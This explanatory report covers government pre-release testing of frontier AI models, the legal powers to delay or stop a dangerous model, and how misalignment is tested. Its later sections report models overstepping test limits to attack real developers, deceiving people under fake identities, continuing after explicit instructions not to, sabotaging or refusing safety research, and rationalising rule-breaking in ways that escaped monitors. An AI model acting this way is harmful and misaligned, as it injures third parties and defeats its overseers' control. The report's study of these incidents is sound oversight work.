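# Government testing of AI models before release and the legal power to stop a dangerous one

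## What it takes for a government to stop an AI model

Government testing of AI models before release began in 2023, when Britain and the United States announced public bodies to examine the most capable systems. These bodies test new models, often before the public can use them, and share the results with the developer and the rest of government. But few governments have a clear legal power to make a company hold back a model that has done badly in tests but has not yet hurt anyone.

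### Frontier models and misalignment

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and software, answer questions across most fields and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. "Frontier model" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes. Some definitions compare models with one another. The safety commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of ability tests.

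Comparisons like these measure what people care about, but nobody can apply them until a model exists and someone has measured it. Lawmakers have tended instead to count training operations, the calculations computers perform to train a model. A developer knows roughly how many there will be before training starts. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists two such thresholds: 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, and 10^26 in a US executive order, which is not. The US order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real clusters run well below their maximum.

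The count is an imperfect measure of capability, and probably a worsening one. Developers now get more of their gains from rewarding a model for good answers after its initial training and from letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses this shift as an example of how a stand-in for capability can fail. Researchers cited in *Beyond Training* identified four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold, including refining an existing smaller model.

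Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer did not intend, including deceiving the people who oversee it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it a little more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment can arise because developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, and the score only approximates what they want. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of checks may learn to write good code or to tamper with the checks. Ordinary errors, such as an invented legal citation, are also unintended, so the line between error and misalignment is blurry. The cases that matter most here are those in which a model works against its instructions or hides what it has done.

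Misuse occurs when a person asks a model for help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack, and the model provides it. A government can reduce misuse by limiting who has access to the model. Limiting access does much less about misalignment, because a misaligned model can do damage even when its users, including its developer, are careful and well-meaning.

### From training to release

Developers build a model in stages, which overlap in practice according to Bengio and colleagues. First, in pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips process a very large amount of text and other data for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards, alternating between refinement and testing until it meets their specifications. Pre-deployment testing is any examination of the model before the developer offers it to customers or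 the public. The access window is the part of the pre-deployment period when a government may take part in testing.

A developer can use a model in its own business well before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that its staff became on average four times as productive with it. A misaligned model used this way could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that will train its successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release because a company's choices about it shape which products exist later and when. A rule that applies only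 from the day of release therefore can't prevent harm that internal use causes before then.

Developers can release a model more or less widely. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). In a public release, anyone may use the model, usually through an app or a connection to the developer's servers. Some developers go further and publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

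A model becomes harder for a government to stop as it is released more widely. While only the developer uses it, an order to switch it off affects one company. After a public release, the order may also interrupt the work of thousands of customers, who will object, some with good reason. Once the weights are public, switching off the developer's own systems would make little difference, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

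### Four different powers

A government can draw on four legal powers to stop a dangerous model, and it may hold any one of them without the others. In November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated these powers separately in *Guardrails for growth*. The ten gaps it lists in British law include the lack of statutory access to models, the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

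The power to see is a government's right to know that a model exists, what the developer plans to do with it, and what the developer's own tests found. Food inspectors have this kind of power when they may enter a factory and read its records. They learn what the company knows, but they may learn nothing about a problem the company has not looked for.

The power to test lets a government's own staff examine a product. The US road safety regulator does this when it buys new cars and crashes them into barriers. It needs no permission because anyone can buy a car. An unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers, so officials can test it only if the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to let them.

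Drug regulation is a familiar example of the power to delay. An American company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. This kind of permission is a license. Trials of a new drug in humans are instead subject to a notice period. The company must notify the FDA and wait 30 days, after which it may begin unless the agency objects. If the FDA is too slow or understaffed to act, the medicine stays off the market but the trial can go ahead.

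The last power, the power to stop, applies to a particular product, often one already in use. Aviation regulators used it on the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the United States two days after that, and the American ban lasted 20 months. A product recall goes further because the maker has to get back or repair what it has already sold. For AI, the equivalent is a stop order, a binding government order to suspend, restrict or withdraw a particular model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the order resembles a grounding and can take effect within hours. If the weights are public, it resembles a recall, except that nobody knows who has copies.

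Regulators in other fields can have strong legal powers while doing little testing of their own. The FDA runs few drug trials itself and mostly reads the manufacturer's data, but it can refuse approval. American carmakers certify their own compliance and need no approval before they sell a new car, but the road safety regulator can order a recall once it finds a defect. With AI, by contrast, governments have usually had capable testers who had no authority to act on what they found.

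### How government testing bodies arose

That position goes back to how governments set up the testing bodies. Part of the worry in 2023 was that by the time officials understood a new technology, it might have spread too far to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents the new bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore as an attempt to learn about the risks sooner.

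Britain moved first. It started a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and on November 2 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that this would become the AI Safety Institute. The phrase "AI safety institute" has since become a general name for government bodies that test advanced models. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed loss of control among the institute's first four areas for testing. This area included a model's ability to deceive its human operators or adapt to their attempts to intervene. Testing for misalignment was therefore part of the institute's job from the beginning, but it was given no authority over releases. The paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

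President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute soon afterward. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies developing certain powerful models. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until officials wrote a more precise definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 4.2 gave no official the power to stop a company from releasing a model, even if its report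 showed serious dangers.

Even the duty to report ended when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. On February 14, the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech, though the minister responsible said its work would not change. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) linked the change to the new administration's preference for innovation. CAISI remained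 part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, and slides from NIST (2025) describe it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

The names probably matter less than they seem to, because neither institute had the power to stop a model in the first place. CAISI has gone on testing under voluntary agreements, which it widened in May 2026. The Commons committee criticizes the British arrangement because voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that public testers get access to a model before release, or that any action follows when they and the company disagree about whether it is safe.

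### An example model

It is hard to compare legal powers in the abstract, because each has its own trigger. A single hypothetical case makes the comparison easier. The example model does not exist, but nothing about it is far-fetched:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
- Testers put it through 1,000 scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving. In 20 of them it deceived its overseers or sabotaged the task it had been given.
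- It has harmed no one.
- Its developer already uses it internally.
- Public release is due in 30 days.

The model was trained with enough computing power to exceed both the European threshold and the old American one, so there is no need to argue about whether it counts as a frontier model. The case is difficult because the model has not caused any harm. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, whereas an official here has only a test result and a forecast. Because the model is in use internally, delaying its release would leave it running where it might do the most damage. Thirty days is the length of the voluntary government review that a US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to accept.

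Twenty failures in 1,000 is a rate of 2%, though sampling error alone means the true rate for scenarios like these could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%. How often such scenarios occur in real use is far less certain. If the released model handles ten million tasks a day, one task in 100,000 resembles the test scenarios, and the model behaves as it did in the tests, it will deceive or sabotage about twice a day. If only one task in 100 million resembles them, it will do so about once in 500 days. Officials cannot determine from the tests which of these is closer to the truth. The tests may also understate the problem, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

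A reasonable official could read this record and want the release postponed, want the model switched off inside the company as well, or decide that a 2% failure rate under deliberate temptation is tolerable with good monitoring. Either of the first two would require a legal basis that the developer could not decline. The remaining questions are who could lawfully stop this model, on what evidence, and how fast.

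## Getting access to a model before release

No national law in the United States or Britain requires developers to let officials test an unreleased model, so governments have to ask. The large American developers have mostly agreed. But in 2026 the White House began asking for more than access to new models, and it became less clear whether companies could refuse.

### The American testing agreements

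CAISI gets models through agreements with individual companies. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two companies promised access to their major new models before and after public release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson called them "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, normally records what the parties intend to do and isn't enforceable in court.

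By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government national security experts. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, so testers can ask a model questions whose correct answers are secret.

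Most of this work concerns national security, meaning what a model could help an enemy or a criminal do. Microsoft described its own agreement a little differently, saying it would work with government scientists to test systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours" and build shared datasets and testing procedures, as reported in Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Unexpected behavior is much closer to misalignment than hacking skill is. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

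The five companies on CAISI's list in May did not include Meta or Nvidia, which also develop frontier models, or any Chinese developers. CAISI has still published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. CAISI could test those models without permission, but only after release.

The public has few ways to check how the agreements work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 versions did not provide for publishing test results. In June 2026, Rozen, Acharya and Shakil of Reuters reported that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (*Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*).

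### What testers can receive

Access can range from a login to a complete copy of the model. With a login, testers send prompts to the model and read its answers, much as a customer would. That would be enough to rerun the example model's 1,000 scenarios and check whether it still misbehaves in about 20.

The version that the public will use would be less useful for finding out what the model is capable of. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them, so a tester who asks for help with a cyberattack may learn only that the refusals work. NIST reports that developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This access has a drawback when testing for misalignment, because removing safeguards can change how a model behaves, and officials mainly want to know about the version that people will use. Officials would therefore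 need access to both versions.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The full text, called the reasoning trace, could help testers work out whether the example model misunderstood its task in those 20 scenarios or set out to deceive. The trace isn't conclusive, because a model does not always write down what drives its answer.

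Having the weights would give testers the most freedom. They could run the model on government computers without the developer seeing their questions, and study or alter its internal workings. But the weights are also what a thief would most want, and running a frontier model takes a lot of specialized hardware. As a compromise, testers could use inspection tools on the developer's machines.

Testers also need time from the developer's engineers, who know how to set the model up, what earlier versions did and what went wrong in training. Without their help, a government team could spend much of a short access window getting the model to work properly. NIST's announcement mentions reduced safeguards and classified testing but doesn't say whether CAISI gets access to reasoning traces or weights.

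### Whether a president can require testing

While CAISI was signing its new agreements, the White House was considering a larger scheme. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, and some wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the president probably could not force companies to take part in testing before release. They considered three laws and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either for this purpose would stretch its meaning further than courts would likely accept.

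Ball and Frazier took the Defense Production Act more seriously, since President Biden had relied on it for his reporting requirement. Title I of the act lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other work, and Title III offers loans and grants to increase production. Title VII contains various powers, including the power to gather information from companies. Ball and Frazier read this power as a way to inspect books and records for weak points in supply chains. They thought none of the three titles comfortably covered making a company hand over a model.

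This review was presented as preliminary, and it left out export-control law. Five weeks later the administration used that law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Export controls do not require anyone to submit a model for testing, but the threat of them gives a company a strong reason to agree.

Ball and Frazier also saw no need to compel companies. They proposed that companies give CAISI each model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model posed a serious hacking threat, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, the decision would make a federal fund available to help hospitals, local governments and businesses look for weaknesses and fix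 them.

The proposal reflected concern over UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Ball and Frazier expected companies to cooperate because none would want the blame for an attack after skipping federal testing, particularly just before an election, and because they would prefer a short voluntary window to a mandatory system.

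The proposal seems sensible as a defense against hacking, because defenders can use the three weeks to repair their software before the model goes on sale. It would do much less about misalignment. A hospital can patch a known security flaw, but no patch protects it from a model that deceives its own developer. The useful response then is to hold back or change the model, and the proposal leaves that decision to the company.

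### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Its third section gave agencies 60 days to set up a test and a voluntary system of early access.

The test is a classified set of measurements of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Agencies must choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models cross it. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance what score would make its model covered.

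Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who will get it early.

The 30 days end when partners get the model, not when the public gets it. Suppose the developer of the example model plans to give it to selected companies two weeks before the public release. If the public release were 30 days away, the government would have at most 16 days before those companies get it. The order also doesn't affect the developer's internal use, which can continue during and after the review.

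The example model probably would not be covered. The test measures skill at hacking, and a model that deceives its overseers in 2% of test scenarios might be only average at that. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security threats such as cyberattacks. The choice of agencies fits that reading. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, while the Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

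Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an idea then circulating in Washington. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that the president could not have created such a system by order without an existing or new statute to support it.

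The clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a license. They can still restrict a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. So the export-control action ten days later went against the spirit of a voluntary program, but probably didn't violate the wording of the order.

The NYU center also argues that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities could support a mandatory system later. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where testers can check whether a break-in succeeded. A mandatory system for misalignment would need a different test.

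The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the voluntary approach could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The order leaves the definition to officials and provides no new money. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many models could also attract spies and criminals. Companies that take part may face closer questions about their models' design, training data and test results, which could discourage them from joining.

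The second of the three gaps looks most serious for misalignment. Even if every developer took part and the NSA had unlimited time, it would still be testing for something other than misalignment.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies met or nearly met the deadline. In early August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that the White House had arranged to go through the framework with the four companies but did not disclose how it would measure models or what companies would have to report.

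The public has not seen the framework's text. It was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

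There is a reasonable case for keeping the government's test questions secret, since developers could train models to do well on published questions and attackers could see what officials fear most. That doesn't explain why the government withholds the review procedure, including who decides, by when, and how a company can object. The secrecy also favors large companies, because a small developer can hardly prepare for a review whose rules it has never read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers who release their models openly were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

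A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents involving their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such an instruction creates no legal duty unless a statute backs it.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing center to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), called the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, apparently a new name for CAISI. A company may be less willing to lend an unreleased model to the center's technical staff if it thinks their findings will go straight to political officials.

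### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

The White House had influenced a release before the framework existed. On June 26 OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to its GPT-5.6 models instead of releasing them to everyone, as it had planned. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and that the company had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI also said it did not want such arrangements to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

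The request divided the president's allies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting the best American models would undercut the administration's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

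The White House also took a larger role in deciding who gets models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen the companies in their early-access programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, which let selected organizations use powerful models to find security flaws. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could have access, but a White House official said the White House does not provide approvals for releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The order had described government and developers choosing partners together. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the lists of companies now needed government approval, though the White House still called participation voluntary.

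Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who sees them first and when the public can have them, though no single step created a license. Companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch. Conner mainly fears that a president could abuse this power by secretly giving one political party early access before an election, holding back a company's model while a favored competitor released its own, or demanding changes to what a model says.

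Conner does not object to every restriction, and accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Some commentators with different politics share his diagnosis. A post from the pro-innovation Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

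The White House official and Conner may both be right. The official is talking about formal approval, and nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, while Conner is describing what a company can expect if it says no. The public evidence for a settled system is fairly thin, consisting mainly of one release that the government slowed by about two weeks and anonymous accounts of how it vets partners.

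The legal difference matters in practice even if companies behave the same way in both cases. A company that is refused a license can usually ask for reasons and go to court, but one that accepts a request has no decision to challenge, and outsiders may never learn what evidence prompted the request. Requests are also unreliable for the government, because the example model's developer could release it on schedule if it thought officials were bluffing. Officials would then have to find a real legal power quickly.

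### Britain's access and the American request

UK AISI is in a weaker position than CAISI. Both rely on voluntary access, but most of the models UK AISI wants to test belong to companies in another country, whose government can ask them not to cooperate.

Koopman's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated reason, also reported in a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies.

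Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that access was at first limited to American organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen it. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The institute did receive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said it still had strong relationships with all frontier developers.

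Letting American agencies go first makes some sense if a model can find flaws in their networks. For misalignment testing, though, the delay has a drawback and little obvious benefit. A second team may try scenarios the first did not think of, but it can help only if it gets the model while there is still time to make changes. If American testers used the whole 30-day window, British testers might not start until the day other partners received the model.

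The White House soon withdrew its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without defying the administration. Neither the request nor its withdrawal required a change in the law. If Washington made the request again and the developer complied, British ministers would have no legal means of getting the next model.

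## Testing for misalignment in the time available

Testers with access to an unreleased model can usually measure its abilities more easily than its misalignment. A single break-in during a hacking test proves that the model can hack. Misalignment is about what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A model that could easily deceive its overseers may never do so, and one that has behaved well a thousand times may misbehave on the next task. So testers have to create situations that give the model an incentive to misbehave and count how often it does.

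### How testers look for misalignment

In a typical test, testers give the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't. UK AISI has often had the model act as a coding assistant inside an AI company, with tasks that include safety research on future models. A model that objected to the research could quietly do it badly, so testers look for signs of that.

Testers need many such situations, so they use AI to produce them. UK AISI works with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, simulates everything the tested model deals with, such as the computer's replies, websites, and the people who answer its emails. Nothing the tested model does reaches the real world. Another AI model then grades the transcript. But the auditor makes mistakes, and a capable model may notice them and conclude that the situation is fake.

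In some tests, testers give the model a record in which it seems to have already begun sabotaging its task, and see whether it continues. This produces more failures to study, but it can't measure how often the model would start sabotaging a task on its own.

Testers also read the model's reasoning trace, but they cannot independently verify it because the model itself produces it.

The last method compares how a model behaves when it does and doesn't seem to think it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make a badly behaved model look good. The simplest comparison sorts runs by whether the model's reasoning mentions a test. But the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the least realistic scenarios may also be the least tempting to misbehave in. A better comparison changes one clue in a scenario and leaves everything else the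 same. Neither approach detects awareness that the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also uses tools that examine a model's internal workings.

### Early tests for sabotage

UK AISI has tested several Anthropic models for sabotage before their release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined four frontier models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They confirmed no case of a model sabotaging safety research, but the early Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research. A refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because the person who assigned the work can see it.

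UK AISI later tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 alongside two older models. It used both designs, one in which the model had to start the sabotage and one in which the record showed sabotage already under way. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, no model started sabotage, but Mythos Preview continued existing sabotage in 7% of cases.

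These results are mildly reassuring. But when UK AISI published early findings in November 2025, it warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage its work only when confident of success, and that AISI's testing method might not catch this.

Anthropic's own tests of the next model, Mythos 5, also went fairly well. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. But it also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the model's internal workings suggested it was aware of breaking the rules.

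### The incident of July 2026

A month later, UK AISI found a much more serious failure while testing models' hacking skill. From July 25 to 28, it ran seven models through 122 attempts to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from simulated networks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes this setup as standard for the institute's cyber tests at the time.

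According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28. In 10 of the 122 attempts, models had taken 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly put the intended route to the flag off limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that this made the task very difficult, if not impossible, within the rules. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there that it thought the machine used. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with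 the test.

Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the developers, posing as a human user. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants code in software that the real target will later install. When an outside programmer warned the developers, the model created another false identity to vouch for its code. It called the problems an honest mistake and appeared to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. The developers never accepted it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model was still pressing them when it used up its allowance of text and the run ended.

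UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The institute accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behavior. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar cases and now runs these tests without internet access. Anthropic said its filters for the public version of the model would have flagged the attack immediately. But it said it had never seen a model deceive real people in this way, either in an earlier incident or in its own tests, so its pre-release testing had missed the behavior.

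### What the replays varied

At first nobody knew whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. In August the institute's researchers were still unsure at what point the model had realized this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute and Anthropic each investigated by replaying the run with a simulated internet and changing what the model knew.

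When the record of a task grows too long for a model to handle, software replaces it with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran each model 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. They also asked the models directly about the situation.

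With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any attack after such an instruction is bad. A tester who only interviewed Mythos 5 would have concluded that it understood and respected the limits of its task.

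Several other models also attacked under conditions where, when asked, they said the attack would do harm. For some, including Mythos 5.1, the gap between answers and behavior nearly disappeared when the team instead asked whether the maintainer was real, so this finding depends partly on which question the team asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that the situation was fake. All 15 reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. The researchers think this is evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably from training that rewarded finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training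 to confirm it.

Such reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on reading a model's chain of thought. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a related incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum.

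A reminder of harm made a large difference in Anthropic's early replays but very little in UK AISI's. This may be because the model tends to continue an attack once it has started. The UK AISI replays resumed when the model had already prepared its malicious code, whereas Anthropic's most effective edit came before the attack began. The two investigations also used different kinds of edit, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

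### A new test for the same behavior

UK AISI also wanted to know whether other models would do the same thing in other situations, so it built a test around supply-chain attacks and used it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking challenges. In most of them, the model started with a summary of failed attempts and seemed to have internet access by accident. The team ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each. The team does not say how many days it had for testing.

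GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs, but in 4 of 49 after the team added a sentence to the instructions ruling out anything not listed as in scope.

In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs. The software always replied with a standard message telling the model to continue using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs the model treated this as approval. A developer could fix part of this problem before release by changing the automatic reply.

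For the test, the team had switched off OpenAI's hacking filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behavior. OpenAI later released the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues later compared eight models on the same kind of scenario:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
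| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

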